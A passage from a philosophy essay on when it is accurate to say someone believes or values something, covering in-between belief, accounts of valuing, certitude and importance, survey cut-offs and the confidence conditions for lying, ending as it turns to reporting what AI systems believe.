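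Moore and Botterill also complain that in-between cases are a "mixed bag". A half-forgotten name is a problem of access. Antonio, who feels sure in church that there is a higher power but doesn't defend religion in debates, has conflicting beliefs. Ben reads that a bridge on his way to work has closed and plans a new route, but drives to the bridge the next morning out of habit. Saying that all three people partly fit a stereotype misses these differences. Schwitzgebel also distinguishes patterns such as forgetting and self-deception, but Moore and Botterill are right that the causes matter, since a prompt might help someone recall the name but would do nothing for Antonio. Yet they agree that we can be "comfortable with indeterminacy" about what an agent really believes, so their report of what some of these people believe may be no more definite than Schwitzgebel's.

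### Divided minds

Perhaps people like Juliet have two conflicting beliefs in separate parts of the mind. One part might guide what she says and the other how she reacts to her students. Representationalists can easily allow this, because nothing prevents a mind from storing both a claim and its negation. Schwitzgebel notes that Mandelbaum goes further. On Mandelbaum's view, if someone tells you that dogs are made of paper, you store that representation and it starts to influence your thinking. You therefore believe the claim, even after rejecting it as obviously false, while also believing that dogs are not made of paper.

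Schwitzgebel objects that saying "she believes both" doesn't help until we add that Juliet acts like an egalitarian in some respects and not in others, and once we add that, we don't need the two beliefs. He also asks how the parts of her mind communicate and how many attitudes they share. Having a representation somewhere in the mind isn't enough for belief, since the early stages of vision contain representations that nobody believes. On his account, nobody can fully have both beliefs, because the dispositions that go with each conflict, as an extravert's do with an introvert's.

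The last point won't persuade anyone who rejects his account, and he admits that it risks begging the question. The first is a good reason not to use "she believes both" as a report, because a listener couldn't tell from it what Juliet will do. But a divided mind could be the right explanation of her behaviour. We could learn from that explanation which of her dispositions will change together, which we can't learn from a list of them.

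We would need more evidence than the inconsistency itself to support that explanation. Suppose Ruth reaches for her coat at half past ten and the host asks her when the last train leaves. If her habit persists only because she hasn't thought of the new time, she should say "23:10" and sit down again. If she says "23:10" but keeps buttoning her coat, the habit doesn't depend on whether she has the new time in mind, and reminding her won't be enough to make her stay.

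## Deciding whether someone values something

Nadia seldom rings her father, but a friend says she values time with him. Whether the friend is right depends on what valuing is and how much of it Nadia needs for the claim to be true. Different philosophers have taken valuing to be a kind of desire, a judgement, a feeling or a policy, and these don't all vary in the same ways.

### Desires, judgements and feelings

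People often want things they don't value. A smoker who is trying to quit may want a cigarette more than anything else and wish he didn't. David Lewis proposed in 1989 that to value something is to desire to desire it. On his account, the smoker doesn't value cigarettes, because he doesn't desire to desire them. Nadia may not feel like ringing her father after a long day, but if she wishes she did, then on Lewis's account she values ringing him.

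Other philosophers connect valuing with judgement. *Do you believe in Deep Down?* (Jahn and Beck, 2023) quotes Gary Watson's view that a person's values are the principles and ends she would name, in a cool and honest moment, as defining a good life. Michael Smith held in 1992 that valuing something is simply believing it valuable, which he took to mean believing that we have reason to act in certain ways towards it.

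Zhang, in *Does valuing ice cream sandwiches make one a true gourmand and connoisseur*, argues that judging something to be good isn't enough for valuing it. For example, a music lover might still accept what she learned in a college course, that death metal has distinctive musical value, but decide never to listen to it again after several concerts gave her headaches. She would judge death metal to be good without valuing it. Kubala, whom Zhang cites, argues that the judgement isn't necessary either, because people can value trashy television without believing it is valuable.

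Samuel Scheffler's account combines several of these ideas. He thinks that valuing something involves at least:

- believing that it is good, valuable or worthy
- being prone to various emotions about it
- feeling that these emotions are appropriate
- treating facts about it as reasons when deciding what to do.

Nadia thinks time with her father is worth having. She is sad when a visit falls through, and she would find it strange not to be. When she plans a weekend, the chance to see him counts in favour of a trip. Her failure to ring suggests only that she gives him less weight on weekdays.

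Rossi and colleagues argue that to value something is to have a *sentiment* towards it, and that there are as many ways of valuing as there are types of sentiment. They reject the view, held by some philosophers, that valuing is a single emotional attitude, caring, and they reject the other accounts too. If love and admiration are two types of sentiment, Nadia may value her father's company in one way and his courage in another. It would then be hard to say which she values more, since love and admiration needn't be amounts of the same thing.

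| What valuing is | What can vary |
|---|---|
| Desiring to desire something | The strength of either desire |
| Judging it valuable | How sure the person is, and how valuable she takes it to be |
| Scheffler's combination | Each of the four elements |
| Caring, or having some other sentiment | How strongly she feels, and in how many situations |

### Dispositions and what lies beneath them

Jahn and Beck think most of these accounts leave something unsettled, which they illustrate with the story of Barak and his partner Abby. For years Barak works hard to resolve tensions with Abby, shares her joys and disappointments, and takes her needs seriously when he makes decisions. Then trouble at work, lost friendships and poor health wear him down, and he does these things less and less. When he and Abby talk about it, he tells her he still values their partnership. Eventually he becomes severely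 depressed and does almost none of these things, but he would still sincerely say he values the partnership.

On what Jahn and Beck call the *surface account*, to value something is to have, "to a sufficient degree", the dispositions characteristic of valuing it. On the *layer account*, it is to have a mental state that represents the thing as valuable. That state normally causes the dispositions, so they are evidence of valuing but not part of it. Schwitzgebel and the representationalists disagree about belief in much the same way.

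Both accounts imply that Barak valued the partnership before his troubles began. Once he is severely depressed, the surface account implies that he no longer does. A layer theorist can say that he still does and cite his sincere statement as evidence. When he talks with Abby, he is still willing to work on their problems but has lost several other dispositions. The layer theorist will say that he values the partnership, while surface theorists may disagree with one another.

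Their disagreement would be about the threshold. Jahn and Beck describe several ways to fall short of it. Someone might have too few of the dispositions, or might lack a whole class of them, as when he does everything a good partner does but feels nothing. He might also have them only weakly, so that he rarely thinks of his partner's needs.

The layer account requires no particular amount of any disposition. A reporter who accepts it still has to decide how much evidence to ask for, but that threshold doesn't determine whether the report is true. A threshold for truth may still be needed, because Jahn and Beck leave open whether the underlying state is more like a belief or more like a desire. If it is a desire, it has some strength, and someone would have to say whether the faintest desire is enough to make the report true.

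Jahn and Beck define dispositions in a way that rules out the objection that depression excuses Barak, as stinginess excused Joe when he kept quiet about his beer. They distinguish being disposed to give weight to Abby's needs from being disposed to do so *when not depressed*, and their version of the surface account requires the first. They admit that surface theorists could define dispositions differently. If a drug would restore Barak within a week, it seems odd to say that he stopped valuing his partnership and will soon start again. But the longer he stays depressed, the less it will mean to Abby when he says he values it.

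Jahn and Beck don't choose between the accounts. They think the choice depends partly on what we want to use the notion of valuing for, since the layer account could explain behaviour more deeply and the surface account encourages people to examine how they live. This leads to a difficulty that has no parallel for belief. Someone might adopt the surface account because she values self-examination, but when she looks at her conduct, she may find that she rarely does it and so, by that account, doesn't value it.

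### Certitude, robustness and importance

More than one thing varies even if valuing is only judging something to be valuable. Smith (2004), in *Evaluation, Uncertainty, and Motivation*, a paper first published in 2002, starts from the idea that such judgements resemble both beliefs and desires. A person can be more or less confident of them, but they can also lead her to act. Lenman (2003), in *Non-Cognitivism and the Dimensions of Evaluative Judgement*, sets out the three dimensions in which Smith says they vary:

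- *Certitude* is how confident someone is of the judgement.
- *Robustness* is how stable that confidence is when she gets new information.
- *Importance* is how desirable she takes the thing to be compared with others.

Certitude and robustness correspond to confidence and firmness in ordinary belief, but importance has no counterpart there. Any of the three can be high when another is low. Here are three of Nadia's judgements:

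| Judgement | Certitude | Robustness | Importance |
|---|---|---|---|
| She should ring her father on Sundays. | High | High | Low |
| She should move to the town where he lives. | Low | Low | High |
| She should take his side in a family quarrel. | High | Low, because she has heard only his version | High |

Smith thinks that how motivated it is rational for a person to be depends on both certitude and importance. One simple way to combine them is to multiply. Suppose the Sunday call has an importance of 2 and Nadia is 0.95 sure that she should make it, while the move has an importance of 20 and she is 0.3 sure of that. The results are

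call: 0.95 × 2 = 1.9

move: 0.3 × 20 = 6

so the move should concern her more. If she were only 0.05 sure about the move, its figure would drop to 1 and the call should concern her more. Smith's argument doesn't need this formula. It needs only the commonsense point that sometimes great confidence in something minor should win, and sometimes faint confidence in something major should.

People who think these judgements are beliefs can easily explain all this. MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord point out in *Metaethical Implications* that certitude is then just the degree of belief, which can vary independently of how important a person thinks something is. "It would be slightly better to ring" and "it would be much better to ring" are different claims, and Nadia can be more or less confident of either.

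### If such judgements are desires

*Non-cognitivists* hold that moral and other evaluative judgements are not beliefs about the world but attitudes similar to desires. On a simple version, to think that lying is wrong is just to disapprove of lying. This explains why people who think lying is wrong usually try not to lie. But Smith objects that evaluative judgements vary in certitude, importance and robustness, while desires vary only in strength and in stability over time. Stability can account for robustness, but strength would then have to account for both certitude and importance. If Nadia's desire to ring her father is weak, we can't tell whether she doubts that she should ring him or thinks it doesn't matter much.

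Lewis's account seems to help because it involves two desires. A non-cognitivist could say that certitude is the strength of Nadia's *second-order* desire (her desire to desire something), and importance is the strength of the desire she would like to have. Smith replies that this choice is arbitrary, since nothing makes it better than the reverse. It also gives the wrong results about motivation. A desire that Nadia merely wishes she had doesn't move her at all, however strong it would be. So she would always act on the stronger of her second-order desires, and faint confidence in something important could never outweigh great confidence in something trivial.

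Lenman answers for the non-cognitivists by appealing to an improved version of the person, who might be cleverer and fully informed. On this account, Nadia's judgement that she should ring her father is a desire to ring him that rests on the thought that an improved Nadia would want her to. Certitude is how confident she is that the improved Nadia would want this, and importance is how much the improved Nadia would want it. Nadia's own desire to do what the improved Nadia would want is separate from both. If that desire is weak, she may judge that she should ring and still not do so, which is weakness of will.

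This looks circular, because calling the other Nadia "improved" is itself an evaluation. Lenman replies that the standard can be justified by applying it to itself. If Nadia wants to follow the advice of someone clever and well informed, and believes that such a person would tell her to keep doing so, the standard needs no further support. He claims only that his account is consistent with non-cognitivism, not that it is true. The account meets Smith's challenge as Smith states it, but it does so by adding a belief about the improved Nadia to the desire.

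Andrew Sepielli tried to do without such a belief by using an attitude that Mark Schroeder calls *being for*. On this view, to think murder is wrong is to be for blaming people for murder. Certitude is how strongly someone is for blaming them, and importance is how strong that blame is. Someone who is sure that not paying taxes is a minor wrong is strongly for blaming people weakly for it. Someone who suspects that eating factory-farmed chicken is a serious wrong is weakly for blaming people strongly for it.

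Bykvist and Olson (2012), in *Against the Being For Account of Normative Certitude*, accept that this lets certitude and importance vary separately, but they think it gets certitude wrong. Suppose someone becomes generally listless and is less for praising charity work than she used to be. On Sepielli's account, she has become less sure that charity work is right. Yet listlessness doesn't make people less sure that 2 + 2 = 4, and there is no reason why it should make them less sure of their moral beliefs. They may just care less about being moral. Bykvist and Olson acknowledge that Lenman avoids this problem, because depression could weaken Nadia's desire to follow the improved Nadia's advice without making her less sure what that advice would be.

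A person can also be for blaming something for reasons unrelated to whether it is wrong. In one of Bykvist and Olson's examples, a demon threatens to torture someone's family unless he is for praising male circumcision. He might come to be strongly for praising it without becoming any more confident that it is right.

Bykvist and Olson's most general objection is that confidence has a natural maximum but desire doesn't seem to, since however much you want something, you could want it more. Sepielli gives *being for* a maximum by copying the rule that a person should be fully confident that something or other will happen. Everyone must then be fully for *either blaming or not blaming* any given action. Bykvist and Olson find this absurd, like saying that if you are less than fully for being happy, you must be more for being either happy or not happy than for being happy.

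They also doubt that anyone could compare the two scales. A person can be surer that 2 + 2 = 4 than that the right action is always the one that produces the most happiness. If the arithmetical judgement is a belief and the moral one is a different sort of attitude, it is unclear what makes one stronger than the other, even if both scales run from 0 to 1. Schroeder has considered treating ordinary belief as being for something too, namely proceeding as if the claim is true. That would allow the comparison, but it would also mean that listlessness could make someone less sure that 2 + 2 = 4.

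*Attitudinal Ambivalence* instead asks whether desire-like attitudes have a feature that Smith overlooked, the wavering that Spinoza described in people who love and hate the same thing. Spinoza compared this wavering to doubt. The comparison is promising for someone who feels torn about a question. It seems less natural for Nadia, who might have doubts about moving because she hasn't thought much about it, without feeling strongly either way.

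### Hoping that lying is permissible

Non-cognitivists also have to explain attitudes other than belief. Beddor's *A Solution to the Many Attitudes Problem* describes Lyle, a compulsive liar who wants to do the right thing. Lyle wonders whether lying is permissible, hopes that it is, and fears that it isn't. If the belief that lying is permissible is a kind of desire, non-cognitivists still have to say what the hope that lying is permissible is. Schroeder called this the *many attitudes problem*.

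Beddor's solution is to analyze the other attitudes in terms of belief and desire. Hoping or fearing that something is so involves, roughly, believing it to some degree. Someone who hopes also desires that it be so, while someone who fears desires that it not be so. A desire is partly a set of dispositions, such as the disposition to do whatever one thinks will bring the thing about and to feel pleased on coming to believe that it is so. Lyle does nothing to make lying permissible because he thinks nothing would. But he would start praying if he came to believe that prayer could change the morality of lying, and he would be relieved to find out that lying was permissible all along.

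Beddor's solution doesn't require Lyle's moral beliefs to represent the world, so a non-cognitivist can use her own account of those beliefs with the same definitions of hope and fear. But the solution is limited as a reply to Smith. It requires Lyle to believe "to some degree" that lying is permissible, so non-cognitivists need an account of degrees of moral belief before they can use it. *Fallibility for Expressivists* addresses that problem more directly. In it, Beddor considers people who say that lying is wrong but add that they might be mistaken. He argues that they are expressing moral uncertainty, which he tries to explain in non-cognitivist terms.

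Smith and Lenman disagree about what evaluative judgements are, but both accept that certitude and importance differ. So even while that disagreement is unsettled, Nadia's friend can ask her how sure she is that she should see more of her father, and separately how much it matters to her.

### Policies and identities

Valuing something seems to take more than wanting it enough, since the smoker strongly craves cigarettes without valuing them. On Michael Bratman's account, as Jahn and Beck report it, a person values something when she desires it and has a policy of treating that desire as giving her a justifying end when she decides what to do. The smoker has no such policy about cigarettes. Nadia might have one about her father, so that she doesn't ask herself each month whether wanting to see him is a good reason to travel.

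A policy seems to be something a person either has or lacks. Bykvist and Olson doubt that it makes sense to speak of degrees of an intention or a plan. One intention may be more likely than another to survive a change in someone's beliefs, but then its robustness comes in degrees, not the intention itself. Moon made the same point about firmly held beliefs.

But Bratman allows a policy to give a desire only a certain amount of weight. Having the policy could then be a yes-or-no matter even though importance comes in degrees, because the amount of weight is part of the policy. A parking rule is either in force or not, whether the fine is £20 or £200. Similarly, Nadia and her brother might both have a policy of counting visits to their father as worthwhile, although hers gives the visits much more weight than his does.

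Zhang also defends a difference in kind, with an example of three people eating ice cream sandwiches. All three think the sandwiches are good, partly because they are delicious. Peta is eating one to win a bet, and would otherwise hardly ever want one. Peter comes to the shop every Sunday because he finds them delicious, and would be upset if he had to give them up. Petra studies the history and culture of desserts, travels to try new ones, and considers herself a connoisseur. Zhang says Peta's valuing is merely *one-off*, if it is valuing at all. Peter values ice cream sandwiches *thinly*, because he wants them for the reasons he thinks make them good. Petra values them *thickly*, because they are also part of who she is.

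As Zhang continues the story, Peter becomes more like Petra by asking her for advice, learning about regional varieties, visiting ice cream shops when he travels, and making new friends along the way. According to Zhang, just wanting ice cream more would not change him in this way, because a stronger desire might only mean that he is "really, really dehydrated".

This is a good argument against a threshold on the strength of desire, but it doesn't show that there is a sharp line between liking something and valuing it. Peter's interests change gradually, and during some months it would be hard to say which kind of valuer he is. Zhang also grants that people can be thicker or thinner valuers, so the kinds allow for degrees. The friend who says Nadia values time with her father probably isn't claiming it is part of who she is. Zhang thinks thin valuing may be the most common kind, and it would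 be enough to make an ordinary report true.

### "Wants" and the scale of utility

Wanting seems simpler than valuing, because everyone agrees that people want some things more than others. Schwarz uses wanting to cast doubt on the debate about belief. Decision theorists represent how strongly someone desires outcomes with a *utility function*, which gives higher numbers to outcomes she desires more. Schwarz thinks it would be confused to ask how these graded desires relate to her ungraded ones, because every desire has some strength and only the word "desire" is ungraded.

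He does think it is a good question whether we can analyse plain reports of desire in terms of utility, and he notes that Phillips-Brown (2021) and Blumberg and Hawthorne (2022) have explored it. The obvious first idea is a cut-off: Nadia wants whatever has a utility above some number. This fails because utility has no natural zero and no natural unit. Take Nadia's choice between the lift, worth 9, and staying, worth 10 with the train and 0 without it. Suppose we double these numbers and add 90. The lift is now worth 108, and staying is worth 110 or 90. If she can't choose between the lift and staying, her credence *c* that the train will run must satisfy

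108 = (*c* × 110) + ((1 − *c*) × 90)

so *c* is 0.9, as it was before. The new numbers describe exactly the same preferences. But with a cut-off of 50, Nadia wants none of these outcomes on the old scale and all of them on the new one, including being left at the station.

Changing the scale doesn't affect a comparison, so one could instead say that Nadia wants something if she prefers having it to not having it. This fits many reports, even when the preference is weak. If she would slightly rather have tea than nothing, "she wants tea" is true. The account works less well when she is torn. At the end of dinner, Nadia may want to stay for dessert and also want to go home, but she can't prefer each to the other. Someone could reply that she prefers staying as far as food is concerned and leaving as far as sleep is concerned. If so, a report of what she wants doesn't settle what she prefers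 overall.

Preferring something to the alternative is not enough for valuing it. Nadia may prefer tea to nothing every morning of her life without valuing tea. Similarly, a smoker prefers having a cigarette to not having one, at least while the craving lasts, but may not value smoking.

### A man who values honesty and loyalty

Suppose Owen says he values honesty and loyalty to his friends. He points out mistakes on bills even when they are in his favour, and he once lost a contract by admitting his work was late. But five times in the past two years, telling the truth would have hurt a friend, and each time he lied. Does he value honesty?

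An *absolute cut-off* needs a fixed scale, such as money. Suppose Owen would give up £600 to avoid telling a lie for his own benefit and £3,000 to avoid letting a friend down. With a cut-off of £500 he values both honesty and loyalty, but with a cut-off of £1,000 he values only loyalty. The figure is hard to choose. Also, if Owen became rich, he might give up £5,000 for either, and so pass the higher cut-off for honesty without becoming any more honest.

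A *comparison with alternatives* needs no fixed scale, but the result depends on which alternatives are used. Owen ranks honesty above money, convenience and a contract, but below loyalty. If valuing something meant ranking it above everything else, nobody could value more than one thing. A more plausible requirement is that honesty outrank the ordinary things that tempt people to lie. Owen then counts as valuing honesty, although someone who considers friendship an ordinary temptation to lie would disagree.

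His five lies also say less about how he ranks the two than they seem to. Suppose we rate how serious each lie was and how badly the truth would have hurt the friend, both from 0 to 10. If none of the lies was worse than 2 and none of the harms was below 6, Owen would have lied every time even if he gave honesty twice as much weight as loyalty, since

2 × 2 = 4

is still less than 6. To find out how much weight he gives each, we need a case where the lie is serious and the friend has little to lose. For example, a friend might ask him to lie in court to save her from a £50 fine. If Owen refuses, he does sometimes put honesty first. If he agrees, it counts for very little whenever a friend is involved.

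The remaining approach is to require a *minimum in every component*. Take belief, emotion and the weight someone gives to reasons, which cover most of Scheffler's list, and give each a score from 0 to 1. Here are invented scores for Owen's attitude to honesty, for the attitude of his brother Leo, who makes speeches about honesty but lies whenever it suits him and never minds, and for Barak's attitude to his partnership while he is depressed:

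| | Belief | Emotion | Reasons | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owen | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 0.70 | 0.5 |
| Leo | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.40 | 0.1 |
| Barak | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.1 |

If each component must score at least 0.4, only Owen passes. If only the average had to reach 0.4, all three would pass, because strong belief would make up for low scores on almost everything else. Requiring a minimum for each component also means the result doesn't depend on how the components are weighted. The weights were what made Ruth and Sam change places when the host scored their beliefs about the train.

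The minimum has drawbacks too. It implies that a scrupulously truthful person who feels nothing about honesty doesn't value it, which some people will find hard to accept. Supporters of the layer account will object that it gives the wrong answer about Barak. It also leaves out importance almost entirely, since Owen would meet it for both honesty and loyalty, and we still wouldn't know that he puts his friends first. But a plain "he values honesty" isn't a claim about how much he values it, so a test for whether it is true needn't measure that.

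A minimum is therefore the best of the three for a yes-or-no report, provided that it is low and that the reporter considers whether honesty was a reason for Owen even when he lied. If Owen looked for a truthful way to protect his friend before each of the five lies, and was ashamed afterwards that he hadn't found one, then honesty was a reason that loyalty outweighed. But if it never occurs to him that there is any reason not to lie for a friend, then honesty isn't a consideration for him in those cases, and it would be more accurate to say that he values honesty with people who aren't his friends.

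## Wording the report

"Owen values honesty with people who aren't his friends" is longer than "Owen values honesty", but it won't lead anyone to count on him to be honest with a friend. When someone only half believes something, a speaker has a similar choice between a shorter report and a more precise one.

Ben, who drives to a closed bridge out of habit, is one such person. In Schwitzgebel's story, Ben reads an email about the month-long closure and then makes the same mistake two mornings running. He leaves no extra time for the longer route. He also persuades his wife to collect the dry cleaning, without realising that the new route goes right past the shop. If a colleague asks his wife whether Ben believes the bridge is closed, she could give any of these answers:

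- *A plain yes or no:* "Yes, he believes it's closed."
- *A graded report:* "He's fairly confident that it's closed."
- *A divided report:* "He says it's closed, but he keeps driving to it."
- *A profile:* "I can't give you a yes or no. He'll tell you it's closed if you ask, and he remembers as soon as he sees the bridge. But he sets off the old way, leaves no extra time and plans his errands as if nothing had changed."

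The colleague learns from the plain yes that Ben got the email and accepts what it said. That is enough if she is deciding whether to resend the email, but if she relies on it when getting a lift from him, she will be late for work. A plain no would be worse, because she would probably take it to mean that Ben thinks the bridge is open, and might start explaining to him that it isn't. "No" is also true of people who have never heard of the bridge, and of people who have considered whether it is open and withheld judgement.

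Sometimes adding a time is enough to make a plain yes accurate. Schwitzgebel allows that all Ben's dispositions may briefly match the belief when he reads the email. If so, "He believed it when he read the email" is simply true.

The graded report is misleading about Ben. The colleague would think he had some doubt that more evidence might remove, but he has none whenever he thinks about the bridge. "Fairly confident" would suit a driver who suspected that the email was about a different bridge, and for people like that the grade is worth including. Li, Pasek and Krosnick (2025), in *A certainty-weighted, belief-based model of political attitudes*, modelled Americans' attitudes to the Affordable Care Act, a health insurance law, using their beliefs about it. In their simulations, a belief carried much more weight in a person's attitude when the person was more certain of it, whether or not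 it was accurate. So someone who reports what a voter believes about the law, but not how sure she is, leaves out something that helps predict how strongly she feels about it.

For a colleague who wants a lift, the best short answer is the divided report, that Ben says one thing and does another. Ben's wife can give it without taking a side on whether sincerely endorsing a claim is enough for believing it. Schwitzgebel (2017), in *The Pragmatic Metaphysics of Belief*, holds that a full believer must also "walk the walk", but people on either side can accept the divided report.

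But the divided report makes Ben sound insincere, and it wrongly places the split between what he said and what he did. Overlooking the dry cleaner's was a lapse in reasoning. His driving may be divided as well. Schwitzgebel imagines a morning when Ben would take the new route if the car in front turned that way, but would otherwise head straight for the bridge.

Divided reports also work well for valuing. Schwitzgebel says he values family over work, but he writes that he leaves for work early, comes home late, and is more elated by his rising prestige than by his son's successes at school. When he asks whether he really believes that family matters more, his best answer is "kind of", but his wife would learn more from the list of what he does.

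A profile is useful even to people whose purposes the reporter didn't foresee. However, it takes longer to give, and Ben's wife has to know him well and still has to choose what to include. If she refused to say yes or no without giving a profile, her colleague would learn almost nothing. A divided report with one or two details is usually a good compromise, and a plain yes or no is fine when the reporter knows what the listener will use it for.

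### When the reporter is unsure

Suppose that Ines, who works with Ben, is a careful driver. If she has read the email, she fully believes that the bridge is closed and will take the other route. If she hasn't, she has no idea. Her manager doesn't know which. The manager's uncertainty is easy to confuse with Ben's half-belief, especially if someone puts a number like 0.6 on both. These sentences keep the possibilities apart:

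- "Ines *probably believes* that the bridge is closed" is about how sure the manager is of what Ines believes.
- "Ines believes that the bridge is *probably closed*" is about how sure Ines is.
- "Ben *half believes* that the bridge is closed" is about how well Ben fits the belief.

If someone needs a yes or no about Ines, the manager can choose one by comparing the costs of being wrong. After a false "yes", nobody warns Ines and she drives to the river. After a false "no", someone gives her a reminder she didn't need. Let the false "yes" cost 4 and the false "no" cost 1, and let correct answers cost nothing. If *p* is the probability that Ines believes the bridge is closed, the average costs are

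saying yes: (1 − *p*) × 4

saying no: *p* × 1

Saying yes has the lower expected loss when 4 − 4*p* is less than *p*, so the manager should say yes only if *p* is above 0.8. If seven in ten of her staff read such emails, and she knows nothing else about Ines, *p* is 0.7. The expected loss is then 1.2 for yes and 0.7 for no, so she should say no. If she then hears that Ines has answered a later email, *p* might rise to 0.9. The expected loss would then be 0.4 for yes and 0.9 for no, so she should say yes.

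She could also ask Ines. If asking has a loss of 0.2 and is sure to settle the matter, it has a lower expected loss than either answer whenever *p* is between 0.2 and 0.95.

The same arithmetic gave Nadia a threshold that moved with the stakes, and that threshold was supposed to determine whether she believed that the train left at 23:10. Here the threshold determines only what the manager should say. It doesn't affect what Ines believes, however bad the consequences of a false "yes" would be.

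### Why the calculation doesn't help with Ben

Ben's wife has seen him read the email, heard him talk about the closure and watched him drive off the wrong way. Asking him more questions would add detail to her profile of him, but it wouldn't bring her closer to a yes-or-no answer.

If she scores how well Ben fits the belief and gets 0.6, she can't use that as *p*, because a *p* of 0.6 would mean a 60% chance that Ben was like Ines after she had read the email and a 40% chance that he was like Ines before. He isn't like either, since he will say that the bridge is closed and will also drive to it. The costs don't fit him either, because a "yes" is harmless to someone deciding whether to resend the email but has the full cost of 4 for someone who needs a lift.

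Someone who thinks a hidden sharp line separates believing from not believing could object that Ben must be on one side of it and that his wife can be unsure which, so it makes sense to give *p* a value. But Ben will drive the same way whichever side he is on, so it is hard to say how a wrong answer would harm anyone, beyond the harm of not knowing how he drives.

### Counting believers

A survey report turns many people's confidence into one figure, and that figure depends on the cut-off. Suppose a pollster asks 1,000 people on each side of the river how confident they are, from 0 to 1, that the bridge will reopen on time. She counts as believers all those whose confidence is at or above the cut-off. (The results are invented.)

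| Cut-off | Believers on the north bank | Believers on the south bank |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 70% | 50% |
| 0.6 | 58% | 48% |
| 0.7 | 45% | 45% |
| 0.8 | 30% | 40% |
| 0.9 | 16% | 30% |

With a cut-off of 0.5, the pollster could write that most northerners believe the bridge will reopen on time, and that this belief is more common in the north. With a cut-off of 0.9, only about one northerner in six believes it, and the belief is nearly twice as common in the south. Many northerners think the bridge will probably reopen on time, while southerners tend to be either very sure or doubtful. The pollster should therefore state her cut-off, as in "45% were at least 0.7 confident", and publish the full spread of answers if she can.

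Real surveys can differ almost as much. The Pew Research Center found in its 2023–24 Religious Landscape Study that 83% of American adults believe in God or a universal spirit. Agiesta, who reported on the study for CNN, notes that only 54% were absolutely certain that one exists. The cut-off also affects how many people count as mistaken. *Misinformed About the Affordable Care Act?* counted people as having a misperception only if they were confident of a wrong answer, and found this far less common than just giving a wrong answer.

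Even a very high cut-off can pick out people whose views aren't firm. Graham (2023), in *Measuring Misperceptions?*, asked people the same factual questions twice, weeks or months apart. Those who were 100% certain of a correct answer the first time gave it an average probability of about 0.95 the second time, while those who were 100% certain of a wrong answer gave it only about 0.75. Some of them might have learned the truth in between, so Graham also measured people's confidence twice within one survey. For the second measurement, people chose between a prize if their answer was right and a fixed chance, such as 8 in 10, of winning the same prize.

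Graham concludes that people who claim to be certain of falsehoods are mostly making "miseducated" guesses, based on misleading things they remember. He thinks any cutoff for how certain someone must be to really believe a falsehood would be arbitrary, so instead of setting one, he compares wrong answers with right answers that people claimed to be equally sure of. He also found that a short exercise improved the measurements. People spent 60 to 90 seconds judging how certain a fictional person should be about the price of gas, and were then told the best answer and why. This made their wrong answers about 40% more stable.

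A pollster should therefore question people more than once before writing that they "firmly believe" a falsehood. A single question about confidence can't distinguish Nadia from Tomas, whatever the cut-off, because they were equally sure about the train. They differed in how easily they could be talked out of it.

### When someone insists on a yes or no

Suppose Ben has an accident near the bridge, and a lawyer insists on a yes-or-no answer to whether he believed it was open. Ben has to choose a word, but her insistence doesn't give him a yes-or-no state of mind for the word to describe. People often need to make a binary decision, such as whether to warn Ines, and they can base it on information that comes in degrees. Whether they also need a binary state of mind is a further question.

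Testimony seems to require yes-or-no belief, because telling someone something is all-or-nothing. A host either tells the babysitter that the train leaves at 23:10 or he doesn't. On the standard view of assertion, a plain statement also expresses a belief in what it states. But the host can decide whether to make the statement by considering how confident he is and how bad a mistake would be for her, and he can add "probably" if he isn't confident enough.

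Lying looks like a harder case. Philosophers usually say that a liar must believe that what she asserts is false, but Marsili points out in *Lying and Certainty* that this doesn't tell us how confident she has to be. Suppose a politician, George, tells a journalist that Iraq has weapons of mass destruction. He is lying if he is certain that it doesn't, and also, it seems, if he thinks it probably doesn't. Thomas Carson suggested that a liar must think the claim at least probably false, but on this view George isn't lying if he is only 0.6 confident that it is false. Carson's weaker suggestion, that the speaker merely not believe the claim, makes George a liar even if he has no opinion and is just saying what suits him. Marsili proposes a condition between these two: George lies only if he is more confident that the claim is false than that it is true.

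Krauss (2017), in *Lying, risk and accuracy*, would look at whether a speaker expects people who trust her to end up with less accurate credences, rather than at whether she believes her claim is false. On this view, liars are to blame largely because they expect to make their listeners' credences less accurate, and the more confident a liar is that her claim is false, the less accurate she expects those credences to become. Requiring her to believe that it is false is like defining theft as taking property worth at least $100.

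To see how this works, suppose a listener's credence in a claim will go from 0.5 to 0.8 if the speaker asserts it. Measure inaccuracy by the square of the distance from the truth, which is 1 if the claim is true and 0 if it is false. (Krauss doesn't depend on this measure, but it is a common one.) If the speaker's own credence is *c*, the increase in inaccuracy that she expects is

(*c* × 0.2²) + ((1 − *c*) × 0.8²) − 0.5² = 0.39 − 0.6*c*

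This is 0.33 if *c* is 0.1, 0.15 if *c* is 0.4, and still 0.084 if *c* is 0.51. It doesn't change abruptly at one-half, which is Krauss's complaint about Marsili's line. But Krauss's own test awkwardly counts a speaker as meeting the condition for lying whenever *c* is below 0.65, even if she thinks the claim is more likely true than false. A speaker at 0.6 is overstating her case, but few people would call her a liar. Marsili's line seems closer to what people mean by "lie", while Krauss's measure may be better for judging how much harm the speaker expected to do. Either way, we can decide whether someone lied from her confidence, without asking whether she also disbelieved the claim outright.

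Marsili also warns that if George thinks Iraq probably has the weapons, say with a confidence of 0.75, "certainly" overstates his confidence by as much as "perhaps" (0.5) understates it. Yet people tend to find "certainly" more insincere, because "perhaps" sounds cautious.

Blame needn't depend on a yes-or-no state either. Aaron Zimmerman argues that we shouldn't treat someone like Ben as though he believed the bridge was open, since it would be wrong to call him ignorant or try to argue him out of that belief. Schwitzgebel replies that we can still criticise Ben for stupidly thinking that the bridge was open, and remind him of the evidence that it is closed. We can also praise Juliet for how well she assesses the research on race, but not for having deep egalitarian convictions. Even if Buchak is right that blame depends on belief and not just on high credence, a person could have the belief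 only in part, and we could blame her for that part.

Knowledge is the best candidate for a state that requires outright belief, since most philosophers think that nobody knows something without believing it. Yet Ben's wife might well say, "Why aren't you allowing extra time? You *know* the bridge is closed." Schwitzgebel thinks she would be right, just as he thinks that Kate may know when Elizabeth I died without clearly believing it. Ben might protest that he forgot, and it is odd to say that someone knows what he has forgotten. But he didn't have to learn about the closure again when he saw the bridge, which suggests that he knew about it the whole time. If so, his wife can answer a plain yes to "Does he know?" but not to "Does he believe it?"

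## Reporting what an AI system believes

Ben's wife can watch him drive and ask him about the bridge. Someone who reports what an AI system believes can also ask it the same question a thousand times, starting afresh each time, and record what goes on inside it as it answers. But these measurements often disagree, and it isn't obvious that any of them measures belief.

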